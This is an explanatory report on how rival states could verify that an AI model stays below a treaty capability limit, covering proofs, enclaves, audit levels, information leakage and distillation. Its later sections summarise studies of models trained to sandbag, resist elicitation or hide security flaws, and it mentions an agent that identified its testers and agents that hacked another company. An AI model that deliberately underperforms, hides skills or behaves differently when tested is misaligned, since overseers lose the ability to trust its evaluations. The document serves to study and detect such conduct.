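1. A and B write out the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications. Proof systems use whole numbers, so they also agree on how to round the model's decimals.
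2. A commits to the weights, and only then does B reveal the questions.
3. A runs the model and commits to every intermediate result.
4. A answers random checks, which it could pass only if those results follow from the list. To keep A from choosing easy checks, a hash of its commitments usually supplies the randomness.

A random check can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A claims that

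$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. A checker can test the claim without redoing the multiplication by picking a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplying both sides by it. On the left, the second matrix turns the pair into (17, 23), and the first turns that into (63, 143). On the right, A's claimed answer gives (63, 145). The results differ, so the claim is false. If all arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and the checker draws each number from the $p$ possible values, a wrong answer passes with probability at most $1/p$. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the check about 300 million. In a zero-knowledge proof, A performs checks like this on numbers that stay hidden behind its commitments.

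Checking a proof therefore takes little work, but producing one takes A a lot, because A has to do cryptography on top of every step of the model's calculation. Schnabl and colleagues compared their enclave with a proof system that Tobin South and others published in 2024, and they describe the proofs as orders of magnitude slower. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as running the model, a set of short questions that takes one minute to run would take about 17 hours to prove, and a set of long tasks that takes a day to run would take almost three years.

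This is one reason proofs suit fixed question sets. Another is that A and B must write down the whole calculation in advance. The calculation for a multiple-choice question is short and predictable. If the model browses the web and runs programs, its next step depends on what those tools return. A would also have to prove that the browser and operating system worked correctly, or B would have to supply everything the tools return.

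A zero-knowledge proof also does not hide B's questions from A, because A runs the test. A commits to the declared model before seeing the questions, so it cannot train that model to fail them. But B cannot reuse the questions afterward, and it cannot include any that are dangerous to share. In the usual form of these proofs, B also learns the model's architecture, since that determines the list of operations.

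### How governments test models today

Governments test leading models before release by agreement with the developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first such agreements between the US government and Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the British institute's work with the two companies as voluntary.

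Outside testing can produce findings that governments care about. In April 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

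Five months later, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would now review leading models. A treaty inspector would need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

These institutes also have trouble getting comparable results from each other's methods. Institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, and focused on how to run the tests rather than on the scores. UK AISI says earlier exercises showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on the results. Unlike A and B, these institutes were friendly and had no stake in whether a model passed.

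Interactive tests create a further difficulty because a model may work out who is testing it. When UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. The agent had no secret weights to protect or treaty to evade, but a model that can identify its testers has the information it would need to behave differently for inspectors.

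### When one state tests another's model

The United States already tests Chinese models without China's help. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 with public weights on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability was close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

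CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is the clearest case of one government measuring a rival country's model. It needed no enclave or neutral facility because the weights were public. CAISI could run the model on its own computers, keep its test questions private and use as many prompts and tools as it had time for.

The case is less helpful on deception, because Z.ai wanted its model to look strong and faced no limit that gave it a reason to hide anything. CAISI also compared the model with known American ones, which is easier than showing that it stays below a fixed ceiling. And the method covers only models whose weights a company chooses to publish, while a state with a model near a treaty limit would have a strong reason to keep its weights private.

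### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers of private models can bring evaluators in instead of sending the weights out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate. Inspectors in nuclear power already work on site.

Some reviewers have seen more than the public. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This let METR check the company's reasoning more closely, but METR still relied on what Anthropic chose to write down.

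In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises after its agents had hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But they and OpenAI had agreed beforehand to exclude how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the investigation did not cover the training run, as MINT Research notes.

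Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine that part. In a July 2026 proposal summarised by MINT Research, Apollo argues that a tendency to scheme may appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, the only one most evaluators test. Its proposed assessments would cover earlier versions of the model, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs. A state inspector could use the same evidence to look for training that taught a model to fail tests, but this evidence would also be among the most valuable information a host has.

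*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and get little other information. At the highest, they can examine the weights and receive comprehensive documentation, which probably gives the most accurate assessment. Secure facilities could make the highest level more acceptable to companies, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a gap between possible facilities and those in use.

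Laws are starting to replace some voluntary arrangements. According to MINT Research, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. These audits will check whether a company complies with the law's own requirements, which do not include a limit on capability.

### How far this is from inspecting a deceptive host

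In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. This scale is useful for comparing the pilots and outside tests with a treaty inspection. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company says on trust. At the top level, they assume that a well-funded host will exploit any opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues defined the top level with US–China agreements in mind and call its results "treaty-grade".

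| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of prompting one system, plus limited documents | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
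| AAL-3 | Years of access to all weights, processes and decisions | Sabotaged monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous monitoring, attested hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain and are also highly uncertain about the costs. Several of them work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits, including AVERI, so they may lean towards optimism about what audits can achieve.

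Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous skills that show up under standard tests, but it can't detect intentional concealment, so it is unsuitable for checking compliance with a capability limit. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a party that expects the host to deceive it whenever possible. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

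As of January, enclaves had protected both sides' files only in tests of small stand-in models. By August, one had held a commercial model and real secret prompts. AAL-4 would require much more than a working enclave. Auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, several unrelated teams would check the same claims, and staff could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. Hired attackers would also try to defeat the monitoring system. Google's pilot included none of these measures, and its participants did not need them.

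Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-4 finding is that a developer has kept to agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous capabilities. Logs and attested hardware can support such a finding because it concerns what the developer did with its computers. State B needs to know what A's model cannot do, and even complete and accurate records of A's computers would not establish that.

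## What the check reveals to each side

Every test of State A's model gives information to both sides. State B receives at least a verdict, and perhaps also scores, the model's answers and clues about its design. A may find out what B asked. Each side will judge an inspection partly by the information it stands to give away.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this conflict with sets. In the letters of the invented example, $I_A$ is everything A knows and $I_B$ is everything B knows. Each side has a private set, $P_A$ or $P_B$, that it wants to keep from the other. B also has a required set $R_B$, the part of $I_A$ that it needs for the test, and A has a required set $R_A$, the part of $I_B$ that it needs. A privacy problem exists if one side needs something that the other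 wants to hide:

$$P_A \cap R_B \neq \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P_B \cap R_A \neq \varnothing$$

If both are true, the problem is mutual.

"Information" covers files, facts and methods, and also assurances, such as evidence that a secret has stayed secret. A's private set contains the weights, the architecture and the training methods. It may also contain the training data, which could expose A's companies to copyright claims. B's private set contains the tasks and the way it scores them. The two sets of needs collide with these in several places, but often one side can make do with something less revealing:

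| What one side wants | Why the other side objects | A less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|
| B wants to know which version it is testing | Version details can give away the design | A hash or an arbitrary version number |
| B wants a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its skills | That version will answer harmful requests | Running it only inside the sealed machine |
| B wants the probability of each token, which gives a precise score from fewer runs | The probabilities expose part of the architecture | Releasing only the final average |
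| A wants to see that B's tasks stay within agreed bounds | A could train against them | B commits to the tasks with a hash and reveals a random few afterwards |

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most existing work protects only the developer. Outside testers usually send their prompts through a service run by the developer and have to trust the developer's promise not to record the prompts. To avoid exposing their fully private questions, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, used a "semi-private" set when they tested OpenAI's o3 model.

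### What the host can learn

At 1,000 bytes each, B's 500 tasks total about 4 million bits, a tiny amount compared with A's weights. But if A could have trained against the tasks, B needs 500 new ones. If a specialist takes two days to write and check each task, replacing them all would take 1,000 working days, or about four years for one person.

Some tasks would do harm even if A never trained on them. A hacking task built on an unfixed flaw would reveal the flaw to A. A would also learn from the suite as a whole which capabilities B fears most.

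A could cheat without seeing the tasks if it knew enough about how B runs the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then changed the car's emissions controls. Bucknall and colleagues think the company might not have managed this if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer does not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

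Telling the host more may improve the check. After one outside audit, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more access than have them depend on the developer's help. The case for collaboration is even weaker between A and B, because A wants a low score.

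### The inspector's gain, counted in bits

Limiting how much data leaves the test is one way to limit what B learns. A's trillion weights, at 8 bits each, come to 8 trillion bits. Reporting only pass or fail takes 1 bit. The exact score, one of 501 values (0 to 500), takes about 9 bits, and a list of which tasks the model solved takes 500 bits.

The transcripts, which contain everything the model wrote, are much larger. Suppose the model writes 20,000 tokens per task, or 10 million in all. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$, so the transcripts hold at most 170 million bits.

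| What B receives | Most information it can hold | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 1 part in 8 trillion |
| Exact score | about 9 bits | 1 part in 900 billion |
| Result of each task | 500 bits | 1 part in 16 billion |
| All transcripts | 170 million bits | 1 part in 47,000 |

Ordinary text is predictable, so real transcripts hold far less information than the maximum. Even at the maximum, they could hold only about 21 million of the trillion weights, so B could not rebuild A's file from them, however cleverly someone had hidden data in the text.

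This is a solid guarantee against copying the file, but it gives little indication of how valuable the output is. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the secret insights behind a model often amount to a few sentences, or perhaps just one. A sentence of 100 characters takes 800 bits, so the transcripts have room for more than 200,000 such sentences.

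A score can be valuable to B too. Suppose A's model solves 40 tasks in the first year, 65 in the second and 95 in the third. B can see that A is about to reach the ceiling of 100, and can estimate how far its own models are ahead or behind. B would learn more from the 500 individual results. If A's model failed every task that involves power grids, for example, B would know that it has least to fear from an attack on its grid.

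Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, says companies can share test results without damaging their competitiveness. But she is referring to disclosure to the public, the company's own government or an auditor, and a rival government would use the same results for military planning. Sharing some of them with a rival may still be worthwhile. Scher and Thiergart think one purpose of testing each other's models is to calm a race by showing that the other side is moving slowly, and a score of 40 would reassure B more than a bare pass.

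### Training a rival model on the answers

B could also train its own model on the transcripts, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a skill different kinds of output reveal. They trained a small model with 0.6 billion weights on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer that gain to fresh copies of the original model using only the trained model's outputs. For some copies they used the scores the trained model assigns to possible next tokens, and for others its written solutions.

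| What the copy learned from | Share of the gain recovered | Resulting test score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the top few tokens | 12% | about 9% |
| Scores of all tokens | 56% | about 27% |
| Written solutions | 96% | about 43% |

The number of bits in a model's output is a poor guide to how much skill it transfers. A full set of scores has about 150,000 numbers for each position in the text, while a written solution has one token per position. Yet the written solutions transferred far more of the skill, probably because they show how to work through a problem step by step. On programming tasks, they brought the copy up to the trained model's level, while score-based methods recovered less than half of the gain.

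The experiment favoured the copier, because the copy started from the same weights as the model it was learning from. B's model would start from different weights, and A's is more than a thousand times larger. The result shows that hiding the token scores does not protect a skill, but it does not show how much B would gain from one inspection.

Disputes between companies provide evidence on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI. Even DeepSeek's share is 300 times the number of tasks in B's suite.

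In September 2026, three US security agencies made a broader accusation. They named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year and said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

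How much distillation helps a rival is disputed. Toner, testifying in April from public evidence, thought it gave Chinese developers some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She explained that it can speed up or replace some steps in building a model but cannot be used to steal a whole one. The US agencies may have seen evidence that she had not, but they also represent one side of the dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

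On these figures, the transcripts of one inspection would give B a modest amount of text for distillation. Ten million tokens is less than 1% of the billions in the US accusation and half of the 20 million that *ReAD* (2026) gives as its smallest example in its distillation experiments. But B's tasks concentrate on the skills that the treaty restricts, so the transcripts would contain some of the most dangerous material that A's model can produce. The amount also grows with the effort B puts into the test. If B allows ten attempts at each task, the transcripts reach 100 million tokens, well within the range that *ReAD* covers.

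### Clues about the model's design

A model's answers can reveal facts about it that nobody asked for. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a way to estimate a model's size from its answers to 1,400 factual questions, some of them very obscure. A model cannot work out obscure facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and storing more facts takes more weights. Tests on 201 models gave only a range for each model's size, and a model that refuses many questions looks smaller than it is.

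B can also learn from the model's wrong answers. Two models that make the same mistakes about rare facts probably share an ancestor, so B could use these mistakes to find out whether A's secret military model descends from one that a company has published.

Token scores reveal more exact information about a model's design. The model produces them by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has 8,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, the 131,072 scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Anyone who collects more than 8,000 complete sets of scores can count those ways and so learn the length of the list, which is a basic design choice. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers also recovered the matrix itself from commercial services. Limiting the output to text, or to a final score, blocks this method.

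B may also learn from the model's speed. To write a token, a machine has to read from memory all the weights it uses for that token. Suppose B knows that the test machine can read 40 terabytes a second, and sees the model write 80 tokens a second, one at a time. The machine then reads at most half a terabyte per token, so A's model uses no more than half of its weights for each token. A could hide this by releasing the result at a fixed time, regardless of when the test finishes.

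Sensors that B installs to guard the hardware against cheating can also reveal information about A's model. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which an AI inspector classified a model's size from readings such as power use, memory use and temperature.

### When the host owns the building

An enclave should keep each side's files from whoever runs the machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that designers originally built enclaves to resist software attacks, such as one by an administrator who wants to read a customer's data. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current enclaves.

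Commercial data centres reduce this danger with locked cages and cameras, which work because the building's owner wants to protect its customers. At A's data centre, the owner is the party that B distrusts, and it chooses the staff. Cankaya also points out that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica before attacking the real system.

If A succeeded, it would have B's tasks, and B might never find out. Later tests would appear to run normally while A's model failed questions that A had trained it to fail. B would therefore be wise to assume that A has obtained any task used in A's building, unless guards that B trusts were present throughout. Moving the test to a building that B controls would put A's weights at risk instead.

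Both sides also depend on the chip maker, which certifies the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Anyone who controlled that process could produce a valid attestation for a machine that does not exist. Gloria Z considers this one of the hardest problems, because buyers cannot check how a manufacturer handles its keys.

Even sound hardware is not enough if the attestation leaves something out. Auditors from the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this risk when they examined a private AI service for WhatsApp. In the example, the attestation might cover the test program but not a setting that makes the program save every prompt. A could then collect the tasks even though B saw the signature it expected.

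Gloria Z thinks years of hostile testing and more open chip designs could fix most of these weaknesses. Companies already pay for enclaves to sell private AI services, so some of the work will happen without a treaty. However, a company gains little from protecting its service against a hostile state that owns the building where the service runs.

### What the remedies protect and what they cost

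A guarded, isolated room makes protecting the secrets less dependent on the chip. For a whole data centre, Cankaya thinks it is far more realistic to hold hidden leaks below thousands of bits a second than to stop them entirely. That would be slow enough to protect a terabyte of weights. The test room needs a stricter standard, because B's computer handles A's secrets there and even a few bits could matter. If A had trained its model on government files, B's computer could query it about whether A knows of a certain spy and leak the answer in one bit. The room may need only three racks of servers, so the two sides could take precautions that would be impractical for a whole data centre.

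Wiping the memory afterwards protects the weights better than it protects the tasks. A terabyte of weights is hard to hide on a machine that has to prove its memory is full of random data. B's 500 tasks take up only half a megabyte, so they could remain in spare space on the storage drives that a wipe may not reach. Cankaya lists this spare space as an open question. The two sides could destroy the drives instead, but that would not help if someone had copied the tasks during the test.

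Duplicate machines that must agree before releasing a result prevent B's computer from adding anything to the output, but it can still signal by forcing a disagreement. Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults, which would have to be very low because the choice of which tests to disrupt also carries information. If B can cause up to three faults in 100 tests, it has 166,751 patterns to choose from, enough to send 17 bits. A and B cannot simply punish every fault, because an accidental hardware error may look the same as a deliberate fault.

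Reporting only a pass or a fail is the simplest remedy, but it works only if the treaty also fixes the threshold and limits the number of tests. Otherwise B could test whether the model solves more than 250 tasks, then more than 125, and so on, halving the range each time until it had the exact score after nine tests.

The less B sees, the less it can check the test itself. Suppose A's model solves 90 tasks and passes, but the web browser never started, so the model failed all 60 tasks that needed one. With a working browser, it would have solved 25 of those, for a total of 115, and broken the limit. Neither the verdict nor the score would show this. The 500 individual results might make B suspicious, because the model failed every task that needed a browser, and the transcripts would show the cause.

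B can find a fault like this without reading all the transcripts. If it reads 20 of the 500, chosen at random, it has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the 60 browser failures, while A discloses only 4% of the transcripts. The test program could also count error messages and report the total, which would reveal only a few bits. At least for honest mistakes, B can therefore get much of the benefit of full disclosure while A reveals little.

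A and B could also start with just a verdict and disclose more only when a result is close or disputed. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on the steps for this in advance. But if they open the transcripts only after a close result, B can infer from the request that A's model is near the limit. They could make that inference less reliable by also opening the transcripts of a few randomly chosen tests each year.

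These compromises work less well against a model that fails on purpose, because it can write a wrong answer that looks like an honest attempt. To investigate, B would need deeper access to the model, which would put A's weights at greater risk.

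## Whether a test can show that a model stays below a limit

To enforce a limit, State B needs an upper bound on what State A's model can do, but tests give only a lower bound. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when prompted in a particular way. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, as one containing a dictionary would in a test of translation. A single reasonable prompt that works proves that the model possesses the capability, but B would have to try every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

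*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. A model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so a test of behaviour cannot set an upper bound on ability unless the model performs as well as it can. This result applies to tests that only observe behaviour. B could also train the model further or examine its internals, and most of the recent experiments test how much this helps.

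A's model may score low because it lacks the skill, as the treaty requires. But it may also score low by chance, because B's testers did not elicit its full ability, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Statistical methods can account for chance but not for the other two explanations.

### How much of the doubt is chance

Given each of the 500 tasks once in a plain prompt, A's model solves 60, or 12%. The treaty's drafters care about tasks of this kind in general, and the 500 are a sample of them. Another sample might have produced a score of 52 or 69. To find the upper end of the exact 95% interval, B looks for the success rate $p$ at which a score of 60 or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time:

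$$\sum_{k=0}^{60} \binom{500}{k} p^k (1-p)^{500-k} = 0.025$$

The answer is about 15%, comfortably below the 20% limit. If chance were the only problem, B could accept the result.

Now suppose B's testers write better prompts and give the model software tools, and it solves 90 tasks. The upper end rises to about 22%, so B can no longer say that the model complies. With tools and ten attempts at each task, the model solves 130.

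| How B tests the model | Tasks solved | Score | Exact 95% interval | Verdict at a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 60 | 12% | 9–15% | Below |
| Better prompts and tools, one attempt | 90 | 18% | 15–22% | Unclear |
| Tools and ten attempts | 130 | 26% | 22–30% | Above |

A tester who stopped after the plain prompt would have reported a 95% confidence interval whose upper end was 11 points below the score the model later reached. The interval accounts for random variation in which tasks were chosen, but not for gains from better prompting.

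Allowing for luck lowers the score at which a model can pass. The treaty permits 100 successes on 500 tasks, but the upper end of the interval stays below 20% only if the model solves 82 or fewer (16.4%). With 2,000 tasks, the model could score up to about 18% and still pass, so B can reduce the uncertainty due to luck by writing more tasks.

A treaty might also forbid any success at all, for instance at carrying out a complete cyberattack unaided. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

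$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 500 tasks in a test, that rules out a success rate above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. That still allows six successes in every thousand attempts, which is a lot for a model that can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 30,000 failures without a success.

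*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this 1983 bound to AI safety tests. It also considers replacing the number of tests with two rates: how often the testers' methods bring out an ability the model has, and how often they seem to bring out one it lacks. Both rates have to be estimated rather than assumed.

The first of these rates strongly affects how much B learns from a clean result. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A's model has a hidden forbidden skill or lacks it, and that B's methods never raise a false alarm. If the methods expose 80% of models with such a skill, a clean result lowers B's estimate of the probability that A's model has one from 50% to 17%. If they expose only 20%, the estimate falls only to 44%. To estimate the exposure rate, researchers have to try their methods on models they know have hidden skills.

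### Bringing out a model's best

*Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that doesn't say how the model was elicited as a claim about one testing set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds, with the test conditions. B's report on the plain prompt would then read "at least 12%, with one attempt and no tools". That wording is more accurate, but it also makes clear that B hasn't shown what the treaty requires, which is that the model stays below the limit.

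*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring a system's average performance takes large samples, while finding the most it can do takes close work on a few tasks. In that work, people step in when a refusal or a broken connection stops the model for reasons unrelated to its skill.

A treaty test needs many tasks and enough expert time on each, but staff hours are limited. If B has 1,000 hours of expert time, it can spend two hours on each of 500 tasks or 20 hours on each of 50. On 50 tasks, a score of 12% means 6 successes, and the exact confidence interval runs from 5% to 24%. The testers would learn much more about the model's ability on each task, but they could no longer show that its success rate is below 20%.

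B could get some of both by running all 500 tasks automatically and then having experts work on a random 50 of the failures. Suppose the model solves 60 tasks in the automatic run, and the experts get it to solve 10 of those 50. That suggests about 88 more successes among all 440 failures, for a total of 148. Even the low end of the interval, about 44 more, would bring the total above 100. But if the experts couldn't get the model to solve any of the 50, B would know only that these experts had failed.

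If the host is honest, more time and better testers gradually close this gap. A cap on pretraining loss would remove the need to search for the right prompt, but A could deliberately raise its model's loss. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model's failures no longer reflect how well the testers are doing.

### Recovering a skill that a model was trained to hide

To learn what evaluators can find, researchers train models to hide a skill and then try to recover it. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained open models of about 7 billion weights to perform like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, exam questions and explaining faults in code. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples.

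For tasks with long answers, training on one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For multiple-choice exam questions, this took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others. When the examples came from a weak model and were often wrong, the locked model became better than its teacher but did not recover its full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works well on current models but may be unreliable where nobody can supply good solutions, for instance because the hidden skill exceeds that of human experts.

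UK AISI then staged a contest that looks more like an inspection. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify them. The testers had the weights but did not know how anyone had trained the models. They spent 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then 80 more with it. Their stated confidence that each model was sandbagging was:

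| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded confident answers, so their stated confidence was probably higher than their actual confidence. Still, after the first phase they named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model anyone should deploy.

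The testers could not identify Cedar as sandbagging by reading transcripts, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Trying different prompts misled them, because honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them, and the testers did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

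Yew, a small public model that the organisers had padded to look larger, shows how an honest host could come under suspicion. The testers expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they saw its ordinary failures as suspicious. B might react the same way if A trained a trillion-weight model badly.

Training on one correct solution to a task was enough to bring out both sandbagging models' full performance on that kind of task. The testers caught Cedar sandbagging this way, but they ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. A later check found that it raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. Training on other subjects did not raise Oak's hacking score, so B would have to train the model on each skill it cares about.

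The same method also improved honest models, by about 10 points in some cases. Oak gained far more from it than the 13 points its password unlocked. In a noughts-and-crosses task, several models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat a winning game. Further training both uncovers old skills and teaches new ones, and the final score does not show how much each contributed.

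This matters less for a treaty than it did in the contest, because the testers had to say which models were sandbagging, whereas B needs to know only whether A's model can exceed the limit. Taylor and colleagues also found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. A and B could agree to apply the limit to a model's score after a fixed amount of training on agreed kinds of examples. Every model would get the same training, so B would not have to accuse A of sandbagging. The drafters would need to account for this training when setting the limit.

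The contest does not give B the detection rate it wants, because it involved only one team of testers and ten models, including those in a practice round. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons.

### Models that resist recovery

Showing that a model stays below a limit is harder if the model can resist training meant to bring out its skills. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied models that resist reinforcement learning, which has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. A model with 14 billion weights normally passed about 65% of a set of programming tests, but about 20% when it was hiding the skill. Reinforcement learning recovered the skill in a version weakly trained to hide it, but not in a strongly trained one. On a set of biology questions, one model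 got worse under training that rewarded correct answers.

Fine-tuning the same models on correct solutions restored their programming skill in about 100 training steps, using solutions from a smaller model, and their biology skill in 10. Other AI models that read only the answers could also distinguish models that were hiding their skill from models that were actually weak. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming.

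Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model to withstand such methods. Its task was to find security flaws in code. It reported the easy flaws and kept quiet about hard ones. The original model, before anyone trained it to hide anything, went through the same tests:

| Method | Hard flaws reported by the resistant model | Hard flaws reported by the original model |
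|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 71% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by another model | 0% | 76% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0% | 75% |
| 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations | 3% | 32% |
| 2 steps of training on a weaker model's answers | 8% | 24% |

No form of prompting recovered anything. The training methods recovered a little, but they also cut the original model's score by more than half.

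The amount of training mattered as well. With up to 384 steps on unrelated conversations, the resistant model never reported more than 14% of the hard flaws. At 512 steps the concealment ended, and it reported 40%. More training degraded its answers, and by 1,024 steps it missed most of the easy flaws too. An inspector who trained the model too little or too much would therefore have underestimated its original ability.

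The testers in this experiment lacked two advantages that a well-designed inspection would give them. First, they could not read the model's written reasoning. The hidden flaws appeared in that reasoning about as often as in the original model's, so anyone with access to it would have caught the model. Finke and colleagues expect future models to be able to reason without writing such things down. Second, the testers did not train the model on correct solutions from an expert, which had worked best in the earlier experiments.

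The builders in the experiment knew most of the testers' methods in advance. This closely matches the treaty designs, in which A would know them too, because both sides have to read and approve the test program before it runs.

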